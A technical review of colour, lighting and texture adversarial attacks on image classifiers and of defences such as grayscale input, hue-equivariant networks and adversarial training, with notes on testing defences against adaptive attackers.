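The pooled hue networks do not block any perturbation direction, because their built-in hue shifts turn a picture into a few distant versions of it, never into close neighbours. They are also equally fragile at each version. If noise δ changes the label of x, then the same noise with its colours rotated changes the label of the rotated picture, because F(T(x + δ)) = F(x + δ).

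Blocking many of the directions in which an attacker can change an image doesn't make a network safe either. Grayscale conversion blocks two thirds of them, but ordinary pixel noise still reduced the accuracy of Laidlaw and Feizi's undefended grayscale network to 0.0%.

### Where the guarantee stops

Without pooling, equivariance does not guarantee that the label stays the same, even at the built-in angles. The red, green and blue copies of the example filter gave 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4 for an orange pixel, and −0.4, 0.5 and −0.1 after a 120° shift. If the final layer scores a class by subtracting the blue copy's output from the red copy's, the shift lowers the score from 0.9 to −0.3, which can easily change the label. A weighted sum of the three outputs stays the same under every such reordering only if the weights are equal, which amounts to mean pooling.

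Even with pooling, a hue shift can be up to 180°/n from the nearest of the network's n built-in angles. With three angles, that maximum is 60°, and reducing it to 10° would take 18 angles.

A pooled three-angle network responds to a 150° shift exactly as it does to a 30° shift, so the attacker has to search only a third of the colour wheel. Hosseini and Poovendran's 1,000 trials would cover that third three times as densely, so the search would be no harder.

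Trained without random hue changes, CEConv averages 33.33% accuracy on flower pictures over all hue shifts. Its accuracy against an attacker who searches those shifts can't exceed that average, so it mislabels at least two thirds of the pictures at one or more shifts.

Clipping weakens the guarantee even at a built-in angle. Suppose clipping adds an error e to a rotated picture Tx. Then

F(Tx + e) = F(x + T⁻¹e),

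where T⁻¹ reverses the rotation. The network responds as if the attacker had left the colours alone and added the noise T⁻¹e. In a CEConv network with four angles, a 90° rotation turns pure red into (0.33, 0.91, −0.24). Clipping the blue value to zero adds an error of about 62 levels, nearly eight times the usual noise budget. The attacker can't shape this error freely, since it depends on the picture and the angle, but the proof no longer protects the label.

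ReColorAdv falls outside nearly all of these guarantees because it can shift each colour differently. Its RGB lattice has 25 × 25 × 25 points with three coordinates each, which gives the attacker 46,875 numbers to adjust, whereas gray-world normalisation cancels only three channel gains.

Pooled hue networks block even less of it. A 120° shift gives each channel the value of another. ReColorAdv can change a channel by only about 25 levels, so it can make that shift only if the three channels are within about 25 levels of each other at every pixel. The shifts that a three-angle network blocks are therefore available to ReColorAdv only on nearly grey pictures.

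No useful classifier could be exactly invariant to everything ReColorAdv can do. Lowering a picture's contrast by a fifth moves black and white 0.1 each towards mid-grey, just within the attack's limit. A classifier invariant to this change for every picture would also be invariant to 25 repetitions of it, which leave less than one brightness level between black and white. It would therefore have to give almost every picture the same label as a plain grey square. Robustness to ReColorAdv can hold only within a limited distance of each picture, and adversarial training aims for this kind of robustness.

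### Objects recoloured separately

An attacker can also change the hue of only one object. The proof doesn't cover this, because the change differs between pixels. Equivariant convolutions may still help, because a built-in hue shift leaves the pooled features unchanged wherever a filter's window lies entirely inside the object or entirely in the background. Only windows that cross the object's outline contain a new combination of colours.

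The windows grow with depth, and in the last layers of a deep network each one can cover most of the image. The hybrid networks, which pool early, should therefore keep more of their features intact, but *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* did not test this.

A useful classifier cannot be fully invariant to hue shifts applied separately to different parts of an image. If a plain red ball lies on an equally vivid green background, shifting the ball's hue by 120° makes it disappear. An invariant classifier would have to give the ball the same label as an empty background.

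The best evidence that local equivariance helps comes from the computer-drawn solids. Yang and colleagues trained networks on warm hues and tested them on cold-hued objects in warm surroundings. The ordinary network mislabelled about a quarter of these pictures, though the rate varied widely between training runs. CEConv mislabelled almost none with three angles and 0.53% with four. The networks that shift the picture instead of the filters mislabelled 0.04% with three copies and none with four.

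The size of the ordinary network in this comparison is unclear. The 2024 paper describes it as a small network with about 20,000 parameters, but Yang and colleagues (2026) give the same error rates for a ResNet-44 with 2.6 million parameters.

The test also suits these networks unusually well. If the collection's ten hues are evenly spaced, the five warm ones span 144°, more than the 120° between the built-in shifts of a three-angle network. Shifted copies of the training hues then cover the whole colour wheel, and every cold test hue lies within 12° of one. A flower species that is always yellow gives a network a much narrower range of hues, which may be why CEConv did so much worse on flowers at hue shifts between the built-in ones.

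There seems to be no published test of ReColorAdv, or of any other optimised recolouring, against CEConv or either of Yang and colleagues' designs. The papers that introduce the three designs report results only for fixed or random colour shifts, so they don't show how the networks would perform against an attacker who recolours objects separately and searches for the worst combination.

### Does symmetry help against small perturbations?

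Equivariance might also make a network more robust to changes it was not designed for. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) tested this with pixel noise on networks that are equivariant to rotations of the picture by multiples of 90°, rather than to colour changes. As in CEConv, each filter has several transformed copies, but here the copies are rotated in space.

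The table compares a network of ten equivariant layers, trained on CIFAR-10 without attacked pictures, with an ordinary network that had adversarial training. The FGSM attack takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD, a stronger attack, takes many small steps. The figures are percentages of pictures labelled correctly.

| Noise limit (levels out of 255) | Equivariant, FGSM | Equivariant, PGD | Adversarially trained, PGD |
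|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 73.01 | 64.96 | 67.0 |
| 7.7 | 67.09 | 52.37 | 54.0 |
| 12.8 | 60.23 | 37.80 | 42.1 |

If these figures are right, equivariance protects nearly as well as adversarial training, without its drawbacks. That would be remarkable, since noise of 8 levels reduced the accuracy of Laidlaw and Feizi's undefended networks to zero. But Wang and colleagues used only these two attacks and don't give the number of PGD steps, so they may have run PGD for too few.

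Another experiment in the paper gives more reason for doubt, because it suggests that robustness to noise depended heavily on the pictures being clean. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the most robust of the partly equivariant networks combined an ordinary branch with one for rotation and one for scale. When Wang and colleagues changed the brightness of the pictures before attacking them with noise of up to 2.6 levels, this network scored 8.38% and the ordinary one 14.79%. Averaged over 19 kinds of corruption, the scores were 2.95% and 7.28%. A network with only the rotation branch did better, at 13.59%, but fell to 0.81% when the noise limit rose to 7.7 levels.

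The paper's theory doesn't explain the large gains either. It uses a standard estimate of how much noise an attacker needs:

noise needed ≈ (score of the predicted class − score of a rival class) / L,

where L is the steepest rate at which this gap can change near the picture. Wang and colleagues prove that, for rotations, L is the same at all rotated versions of a picture. The network is therefore equally robust at each version, but L could still be as large as in an ordinary network.

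According to a second theorem, the gradient varies little along the orbit (the set of all rotated versions of the picture) and much more in other directions. But with four rotations, the orbit is only four separate pictures. No small change to a picture stays on the orbit, so the theorem guarantees these networks no protection against small perturbations. The same is true of a hue network with a few built-in angles.

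Earlier work on rotation suggests the opposite. *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (Kamath, 2020) reports a trade-off between rotation invariance and robustness to small perturbations. One set of experiments made equivariant networks more invariant by training them on transformed images and tracked their robustness. Another made networks more robust through adversarial training and tracked their invariance. Neither set involved colour, so the effect of hue equivariance on robustness to such perturbations remains unknown, and a defender shouldn't count on a benefit.

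### Ripe and unripe fruit

Invariance causes errors when the correct label itself depends on a change in G. Suppose a network has to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. In two otherwise identical pictures on a grey background, the ripe tomato has pixels of (200, 40, 40) and the unripe one (40, 200, 40). The two pictures differ by a 120° hue shift, so a pooled three-angle network must give them the same label. It gets at most one of them right, so its accuracy on a set of such pairs can't exceed 50%, however long it trains.

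A grayscale classifier could tell these two tomatoes apart because their lumas are 88 and 134, but it could not tell the ripe one from a darker unripe one with RGB values (26, 131, 26), which also has a luma of 88. A dishonest grower could therefore pass off the darker unripe tomato as ripe with an unaltered photograph.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this an invariance-based adversarial example. The correct label, as given by an oracle such as a human judge, changes but the classifier's label doesn't. This is the reverse of the usual kind of adversarial example.

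They showed that ordinary training already produces such errors on a large scale. They built an ImageNet classifier from invertible layers, so its final layer holds as many numbers as the input picture. Of these, 1,000 are class scores and the rest have no influence on the label. They combined the class scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. The new picture looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The classifier was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152.

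Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label well enough, but not for using every feature that matters. A network that can recognise most fruit by texture may therefore ignore colour, even if it wasn't designed to.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also concludes that robustness to small perturbations conflicts with robustness to invariance-based examples.

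Colour invariance lowers accuracy when the label depends on colour, whether the invariance comes from the network's design or from training. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* reports that, in the coloured-digit task where the label includes the colour, networks trained with random hue changes did no better than the pooled CEConv network, which is invariant by design.

How much this objection matters depends on the labels. A recolouring attack, by definition, leaves the object recognisable, so for broad classes such as "strawberry" or "car" the correct label stays the same and invariance to hue agrees with human judgement. In a ripeness test, however, turning a green tomato red changes the correct label, so the classifier should change its output.

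Flower species fall in between. Purple-blue helps distinguish monkshood from snapdragon, so a botanist shown a monkshood in another colour might hesitate too. For such classes, a designer has to decide how far a colour can change before the correct label becomes uncertain, and the network's symmetry can't determine that limit.

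## Attacks through brightness, texture and region-by-region colour

A classifier that ignores colour still responds to brightness and texture. One that ignores only a fixed set of hue shifts also responds to every other colour change, including changes that vary across the picture. Researchers have built attacks that exploit each of these weaknesses, and most of them fool ordinary colour networks more than 90% of the time. Researchers have rarely tested these attacks on networks that remove or restructure colour, so the effect of the defence usually has to be inferred from how the attack alters the picture. In one experiment, a grayscale network did worse than a colour network against an attacker who could change anything in the picture.

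### A grayscale network under an open-ended attack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, tested each classifier on pictures generated separately for it. The generator, VQGAN, compresses a picture into a code and rebuilds it from that code. At each step, the program changes the code slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Three large pretrained models then label the new picture. If their majority label is no longer correct, the program returns to the previous picture and stops. Otherwise it continues for up to 50 steps. The majority vote replaces a human judge, and there is no separate limit on how far a pixel's value may change.

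Many of the generated pictures had visibly different colours, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a grayscale network would withstand them. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with one input channel instead of three. The program presumably computed its gradients through the grayscale conversion, which would make this an adaptive attack. The table gives each network's accuracy on generated pictures as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals, which was 95.4% for the colour network and 93.5% for the grayscale one.

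| Pictures generated against | Colour network | Grayscale network |
|---|---|---|
| The colour network | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| The grayscale network | 67.5 | 44.8 |

An attacker would target the network in use. When each network was tested on pictures made to attack it, the grayscale network kept 44.8% of its accuracy, leaving it about 42% accurate, while the colour network kept 57.8%, leaving it about 55% accurate.

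The grayscale network did better than the colour network on pictures made against the colour network, but almost any other network would have done so too. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues generated pictures against one colour ResNet and showed them to eight other colour networks. The original ResNet kept 54.2% of its accuracy, a second ResNet trained the same way kept 59.3%, and seven networks of other designs kept between 64.2% and 70.6%. The grayscale network's 8-point advantage is therefore roughly what changing networks alone would produce, and removing colour may have blocked very little.

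In the examples Zhang and colleagues show, the images made against the grayscale network change the object's shape more and its colour less. This is expected because changing chroma no longer affects the loss, so every gradient step changes only luma.

The experiment compares only one network of each kind, and the ordinary ResNet's score varies between 51.7% and 57.8% across the paper's tables. The 13-point gap is about twice that variation. The three voting models may also have accepted some pictures in which a person would no longer see the right object. Even so, the result gives no evidence that grayscale conversion made the network harder to attack.

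Training on the generated pictures helped more. A network trained this way was right on about 69% of the pictures generated to fool it, although its accuracy on the originals fell to 87.4%. Adversarial training against pixel noise raised the figure to only about 57%, from 55% for the ordinary network.

### Noise that sits mostly in luma

Even ordinary pixel noise works largely through brightness, which grayscale conversion keeps. In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) attacked three ImageNet networks in RGB, then converted the noise to luma (brightness) and two chroma channels, Cb and Cr. For a ResNet-50 and noise of about 10 levels, the average size of the change was 8.6 in luma, 5.2 in Cb and 5.1 in Cr. Luma changed most in all 5,000 pictures.

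The conversion formula alone doesn't produce this imbalance. If the noise changed red, green and blue independently by a typical amount ε, luma would typically change by 0.67ε, Cb by 0.62ε and Cr by 0.66ε. A larger change in luma means the noise tends to push a pixel's three channels in the same direction, making the pixel lighter or darker.

The exact ratio is less certain, because quadrupling the noise's strength quadrupled the noise's size in RGB, as it should, but increased its size in luma by only about 30%.

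Pestana and colleagues then built an attack that keeps only the luma part of the noise at each step. Adding δ to luma while leaving Cb and Cr unchanged adds δ to each of R, G and B, so the usual noise limit still has the same meaning. The attack succeeded on about 98% of pictures for all three networks with a limit of about one level out of 255, and on every picture with a limit of 2.5 levels.

They also report that luma-only noise is more effective than ordinary noise of the same strength, but they seem to have compared it with a weak version of the ordinary attack. Ordinary noise of 2.5 levels succeeded on 90.6% of pictures in that comparison, but elsewhere in the paper the same kind of attack reduced the same ResNet-50's accuracy on the same pictures to 0.0%. The luma-only attack's success rate matters more here, because grayscale conversion leaves this noise unchanged apart from clipping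 and rounding, and an attacker gives up nothing by leaving chroma alone.

Pestana and colleagues propose the reverse of grayscale conversion as a defence. Their network cleans the luma channel and leaves both chroma channels unchanged.

### Tone curves

Noise in luma is a familiar threat, and adversarial training gives some protection against it, but large, smooth changes in brightness pose a different one. In *ALA* (Adversarial Lightness Attack), Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers with a tone curve, the tool that photo editors use to lighten shadows or darken highlights.

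The attack works in Lab, a colour space with a lightness L and two chroma coordinates, a (from green to red) and b (from blue to yellow). It leaves a and b alone and replaces every pixel's L with F(L), where F is a curve made of 64 straight pieces. With L scaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope of piece t is

64 θₜ / (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₆₄).

Dividing by the sum makes the curve start at 0 and end at 1. If all the θs are equal, every slope is 1 and the picture doesn't change. The attacker takes 100 gradient steps on the 64 θs to raise the classifier's loss.

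The basic version of the curve has only positive slopes, so lighter pixels stay lighter than darker ones. Huang and colleagues found this unnecessarily strict, since new lamps and shadows can reverse the order of tones in a real scene. They allowed negative slopes and started the search from a random curve. The resulting pictures often looked unnatural, so they kept the new lightness values within the original picture's range and penalised slopes near zero, which would merge different tones into flat patches. The table gives the success rate against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures.

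| Tone curve | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Positive slopes only | 84.3 |
| Positive slopes only, with both limits | 74.0 |
| Negative slopes allowed | 94.2 |
| Negative slopes allowed, random start | 99.0 |
| Negative slopes allowed, random start, with both limits | 97.5 |

The full attack succeeded on 96% to 99% of pictures for three other ImageNet networks, and at similar rates on networks that recognise scenes. Pictures made to fool one network fooled others only 19% to 45% of the time. Huang and colleagues judged naturalness with automatic quality scores rather than human raters, so it is unclear how many of these pictures would pass as untouched. The 74.0% figure is perhaps more telling, because a curve that keeps the order and range of tones is hard to distinguish from ordinary photo editing.

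They also tried the attack with real lamps. They photographed 50 objects, computed an attacked version of each photograph with a simpler 16-piece curve, and arranged the lighting to imitate it. The new photographs fooled the ResNet-50 in 80% of cases.

The networks in these tests all received colour pictures, but grayscale conversion offers no obvious protection. The tone curve directly changes the number the classifier receives for a grey pixel, and it also changes the luma of a coloured pixel. Gray-world normalisation cancels a uniform change of exposure, which is a tone curve with a single adjustable number, but the attacker can still adjust the curve in other ways. Pooling over hue shifts doesn't address lightness, and it didn't help hue-equivariant networks on darkened CIFAR-10 pictures.

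Colour ratios come closer to blocking the attack, since they cancel any factor that multiplies all three channels of a pixel. But changing L while holding a and b fixed does not scale the channels by exactly the same factor. The ratio of red to green in a coloured pixel therefore shifts a little, and a white-box attacker could exploit the shift.

The alternative is again to train on attacked pictures. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 6,000 attacked pictures and 6,000 originals. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with standard brightness changes rose from 58.9% to 62.0%. They don't report repeating the attack on the retrained network, so the gain in average accuracy may not mean better security.

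### Uneven lighting

A tone curve treats equal tones equally, wherever they are. Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead brightened and darkened different parts of the picture. They add a fixed pattern M, multiplied by a strength k, to all three channels:

x′ = x + kM

The attack uses 12 patterns. One is a ramp that falls from 100 brightness levels in one corner to zero in the opposite corner, so when scaled by k = −1.4 it darkens the first corner by 140 levels. Others are stripes or a large blob in the middle. The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, because the patterns are the same for every picture.

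The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network lost at k = −1.4, given as a range over the networks tested. There are four smooth ramp patterns, two stripe patterns and one blob pattern.

| Pattern | Loss on CIFAR-10 (%) | Loss on Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramps | 7–15 | 21–33 |
| Stripes | 51–66 | 73–89 |
| Strong central blob | 67–74 | 84–90 |

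The largest losses are the least informative because, at this strength, the blob darkens the middle of the picture by about 200 levels out of 255, which turns most pixels there black. Jain and colleagues consider the attacked pictures still recognisable but report no test with people. If a person can't see the object either, the attack has damaged the picture, and the error isn't evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

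The losses from the smooth ramps, on the other hand, probably understate the threat, because each is an average for one fixed pattern at one strength. Jain and colleagues tested 12 patterns at 23 strengths, and an attacker could try all 276 combinations on each picture and keep whichever works.

The pattern adds the same amount to red, green and blue, so a grayscale network would receive the full attack. White balance can't undo it, since the pattern adds a different amount at each position. Retinex methods are designed for smooth variation in lighting and might reduce the ramps. They are less likely to reduce stripes, whose sharp edges look like part of the object.

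Removing colour might help against one variant. Jain and colleagues also added a ramp to single channels and to pairs of channels, and found the largest effect for red and blue together. Changing red and blue by the same amount changes luma by only 41% of that amount, compared with 89% for red and green. The purple or green cast evidently affected the colour network as well as the change in brightness did, and converting the input to grayscale would remove the cast.

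Retraining worked well against the patterns it included. Under vertical stripes, a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet kept 15% of its original accuracy before retraining and about 88% afterwards. Under the strong blob, which was not among the training patterns, the share rose only from 10% to about 37%. A network trained on some kinds of uneven lighting can therefore remain weak against others, and an attacker who knows the training patterns would avoid them.

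### Borrowed texture

ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, the fine pattern that distinguishes fur from gravel, and texture consists mostly of differences in brightness. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) exploits this reliance with tAdv, an attack that gives a picture some of the texture of another class.

The method comes from programs that repaint photographs in the style of a painting. Such a program passes a picture through a trained network and records which features occur together. For two feature maps fᵢ and fⱼ, it computes

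Gᵢⱼ = Σ fᵢ(p) · fⱼ(p),

summed over all positions p. The number is large when both features respond in the same places. Since the sum runs over the whole picture, it says nothing about where those places are, so the full set of numbers, called a Gram matrix, describes texture without layout. Bhattad and colleagues pair maps from neighbouring layers of a VGG19, because this gave more natural results than pairing maps within a layer.

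The attacker first chooses a wrong label, such as "nautilus" for a picture of a lighthouse. The program then picks the nautilus picture whose features are closest to those of the lighthouse picture and uses it as the source of texture. It adjusts the lighthouse picture's pixels to reduce the difference between the two pictures' Gram matrices plus the classifier's loss for the label "nautilus". The loss has a very small weight, so most of the change comes from the texture. The program stops after 14 steps, or after a few rounds of 14, before the picture starts to look like a painting.

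The attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.0% of pictures for a ResNet-50, and on more than 99% for a DenseNet-121 and a VGG19. To test how visible the changes were, Bhattad and colleagues showed people each attacked picture beside its original for three seconds and asked which was real. People chose the attacked picture 43% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

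Grayscale conversion should remove only part of this attack. VGG19's features respond to both colour and brightness, so some of the borrowed texture is in chroma and would disappear. The grain, stripes and spots that remain in luma would still reach the classifier. An attacker who knew about the conversion could also compute the Gram matrices from grayscale copies and the classifier term from the grayscale network, so that the attack optimised only luma.

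The other colour defences leave texture alone by design. White balance rescales each colour channel across the whole picture, which preserves fine patterns. A hue-equivariant network looks for the same patterns in several hues. CIConv may be the most vulnerable, because its edge map consists largely of fine texture and exaggerates whatever the attacker adds in the shadows. Nobody seems to have tested these defences against tAdv, so this is a prediction based on how they work.

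### ColorFool

Removing colour should help most against attacks that recolour one region at a time. *ColorFool* divides a picture into regions using a network that labels each pixel. It never changes the colour of people, and it keeps vegetation, sky and water within a natural range of colours, because viewers know the colours of these four kinds of region well. Everything else, such as walls, curtains and cars, may take any colour.

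Within these rules, the program draws a random shift in a and b for each region and adds it to every pixel there. It then runs the classifier on the result and tries again if the label hasn't changed. The shifts start small and grow with the number of trials. The attacker needs only the classifier's output, as with the hue-and-saturation search.

On ImageNet, *ColorFool* succeeded on 91.7% of pictures for a ResNet-50 and 99.5% for AlexNet. Defences against noise made no difference. On CIFAR-10, combining adversarial training with a loss designed to keep the classes apart reduced a noise attack's success rate against a ResNet-110 from 96.9% to 50.0%, but *ColorFool* still succeeded on 99.9% of pictures.

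A grayscale network is immune to the chroma-shift attack but not quite immune to *ColorFool*, which keeps Lab's lightness (L) fixed but can still change luma. L depends on the physical intensity of the light, while luma is a weighted sum of the stored values, which have already passed through a nonlinear curve. The table shows how luma changes when an attacker turns a colour grey without changing L.

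| Colour (R, G, B) | Luma before | Luma after |
|---|---|---|
| Orange (200, 120, 40) | 135 | 139 |
| Violet (120, 40, 200) | 82 | 88 |
| Pure red (255, 0, 0) | 76 | 127 |

The leak is smaller than the usual noise budget of 8 levels for muted colours, but several times that budget for vivid ones. A defender can eliminate it by giving the classifier L instead of luma.

Clipping leaves another gap, because it can change L as well as luma. If the attack shifts a light grey wall with an L of 90 by 80 units towards red, which the rules allow, the resulting colour needs more red than a picture file can store. Clipping then lowers the wall's L to about 76 and its luma from 226 to 193. Large colour shifts in light or dark regions will often change brightness in this way, so the attack can still alter the grayscale picture region by region. The attacker has only crude control over these changes, because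 they are a by-product of random colour shifts. I expect the success rate to fall a long way, but there is no measurement to confirm it.

White balance applies the same three gains to the whole picture, so it can't correct both a wall that has turned pink and a curtain that has turned green. It can also make the picture worse, because under gray-world normalisation the recoloured regions would tint everything else, including the people whose colours *ColorFool* had left alone.

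A shift in a and b can turn a grey wall pink, whereas a hue rotation about the grey axis leaves grey unchanged. The shift is therefore not a hue rotation, even when it affects only one region, so a pooled hue network has no guarantee against it. Training with random hue changes has the same limitation, since changing the hue of a grey wall has no effect.

### Steering a colouring program

The other attack by Bhattad and colleagues, cAdv, gets natural colours from a later version of Zhang, Isola and Efros's program for colouring old photographs. The program takes the L channel of a picture, a few coloured dots as hints and a map of where the dots are. The attacker discards the picture's chroma, uses the program to colour it again, and adjusts the hints and the map by gradient descent until the classifier returns a chosen wrong label.

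The program has learned which colours are plausible and where objects end, so the new colours are smooth and mostly stay within outlines. To keep them believable, Bhattad and colleagues limit the changes to parts of the picture whose colour is uncertain, such as an umbrella, which can be almost any colour, rather than a road, which is nearly always grey. They group the pixels into eight clusters by colour and measure how uncertain the program's predictions are for each. They then place 50 hints with the true colours in the most predictable clusters, usually four of the eight.

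In this form, the attack made a ResNet-50 output the chosen label for 99.8% of pictures. The hue-and-saturation search produced a chosen label for 1.2%. People picked the recoloured picture as the real one 47% of the time, so they could barely distinguish it from the original.

When Bhattad and colleagues removed the limits and changed the colouring program, the results were less natural but more revealing. The program tinted a whole picture green to get it classified as a golf cart, like the grass around golf carts in training photographs. It turned a grey road blue to get another picture classified as a tench, a freshwater fish, although a car was still plainly visible on the road.

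Bhattad and colleagues also noticed patches where the colour changed but the luminance did not. In natural pictures, most edges involve both, so such patches may have been rare in the classifier's training data, and they suspect that the attack exploits this. If they are right, removing colour would remove what makes the attack work. A classifier given only L would be immune, apart from clipping. One given luma would still be exposed to the leak from vivid colours, but cAdv keeps its colours plausible and is less likely than *ColorFool* to produce very vivid ones.

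White balance and hue pooling would help much less, because the new colours vary within the picture, and turning a grey road blue is neither a gain on each channel nor a hue rotation.

cAdv and tAdv were almost equally successful against a colour ResNet-50. Grayscale conversion should stop most of cAdv but little of tAdv, so an attacker facing a grayscale network could switch to tAdv and might lose little success, though the changes would be slightly more visible.

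Adversarial training against noise has the opposite strengths. Bhattad and colleagues made adversarial images to fool a ResNet-50 and tested them on two ResNet-152 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The table gives the percentage of images that still fooled each network.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv, hints in four clusters | 14.1 | 12.5 |
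| cAdv, hints in two clusters | 17.4 | 19.4 |
| tAdv, one round | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| tAdv, three rounds | 15.2 | 4.6 |

Adversarial training cut tAdv's success by more than two thirds but had little effect on cAdv. Combining it with grayscale input might therefore let each defence cover the other's weakness. However, these images were not crafted to fool either ResNet-152, and an adaptive attack on the combination could succeed far more often. ReColorAdv did more damage to an adversarially trained grayscale network than to its colour counterpart.

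An attacker can also use several methods at once. Laidlaw and Feizi found that one combination of ReColorAdv with other attacks reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 3.6%, and that of a network trained with TRADES to 5.7%.

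## Testing these defences against an attacker who knows them

An attacker who can choose between recolouring, tone curves and borrowed texture needs only one change that works on a given picture. A fair test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including any preprocessing, and counts a picture as correct only if the model still labels it correctly after every change the attacker tries. Most tests of colour defences do neither, because they apply the same colour shifts to every picture and average the results.

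### Average and worst-case accuracy

A network's average accuracy over hue shifts doesn't determine its worst-case accuracy, which is its accuracy when the attacker picks the most damaging shift for each picture. Suppose a network labels 100 pictures at ten hue shifts each and gets 900 of the 1,000 labels right. Its worst-case accuracy is 90% if the same ten pictures fail at every shift, but zero if every picture fails at exactly one shift. If errors at different shifts were independent, it would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰), but real errors are correlated. The tester therefore has to record, for each picture, whether any shift caused an error.

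Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds of accuracy in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The attacker chose three numbers for each picture: a rotation of up to 30°, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for ordinary networks and for networks trained with random rotations and shifts.

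| Test | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, random changes in training | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, random changes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 92.6 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| One random change | 60.9 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 62.7 | 85.9 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 20.1 | 79.9 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Worst of 775 changes on a grid | 2.8 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 32.9 |

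The second CIFAR-10 network classified pictures correctly after 90.9% of random changes. If its errors were independent, it would have classified 39% of pictures correctly under all ten random changes, but it did so for 79.9%, so the errors cluster on the same pictures. Trying the full grid of changes still lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points.

On ImageNet, randomly changing the training pictures raised average accuracy by 5.2 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5. Training with random hue changes could have the same weakness, and benchmarks that average over hue shifts would not reveal it. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case ImageNet accuracy further, to 52.8%, by trying ten random changes on each training picture and training on the most damaging one, but training took about six times as long. A defender could do the same with hue shifts.

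The gradient attack did little more damage than a single random change, and on one network it did slightly less. The loss rises and falls many times as the image rotates, so the attack often stops at a local maximum. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 changes lowered accuracy only slightly more.

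The loss may be just as uneven around the colour wheel, so a grid search is safer for global shifts of hue and saturation. Steps of 5° in hue and 0.1 in saturation give 72 × 21 = 1,512 versions of each picture, not many more than the 1,000 random trials Hosseini and Poovendran used. ReColorAdv adjusts thousands of numbers, too many for a grid, so it needs gradients.

### When preprocessing spoils the gradient

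Preprocessing can make gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier safer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

The conversion from RGB to HSV shows how this can happen with colour. Value is the largest channel, so it depends only on red for a pixel of (200, 199, 40) and only on green for (200, 201, 40), and its derivative jumps between the two. Hue is also extremely sensitive near grey. One extra level of green changes the hue of an orange pixel, (200, 120, 40), by 0.4°, but changes that of a nearly grey one, (130, 128, 127), by 20°. At pure red, hue jumps from 360° to 0° although the colours on either side look the same. Laidlaw and Feizi got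 a smoother conversion by mapping colours into a hexagonal pyramid instead of the usual HSV cone.

Rounding a channel, like rounding luma, makes the derivative zero almost everywhere, and clipping makes it zero for any channel held at its maximum.

As a remedy, Athalye and colleagues propose running the real preprocessing forwards but replacing it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the preprocessing changes the picture only slightly, the substitute can be the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged.

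"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested an attack on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each channel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. When the defence's designers attacked it with changes of up to about 8 levels out of 255, it kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to zero when the new attack used a smooth approximation of the encoding's steps to compute gradients.

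Another option is to build a smooth version into the defence itself for testing. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, replaced rounding with

round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

This turns 2.4 into 2.064, close to the rounded value of 2, but with a slope of 0.48 instead of the zero slope of rounding. They used the same formula to build a smooth version of the wrap-around in hue.

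A poor substitute for a defence's gradient can make a weak defence look strong. Sitawarin and colleagues retested Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defence that applies a random series of alterations to each picture before classifying it. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and noise of up to 16 levels. The original BaRT evaluation had computed gradients through small networks trained to imitate the alterations. In the retest, attacks using that method left 52.3% accuracy, compared with 36.5% when the gradient calculation treated the alterations as the identity function and 25.2% when it used exact derivatives wherever they existed. Colour conversions have exact formulas, so a tester should differentiate them directly and use substitutes only where the derivative is useless.

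Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for lack of a good gradient:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with access.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger limit on the changes doesn't increase the success rate, or an unlimited attack doesn't reach 100%.

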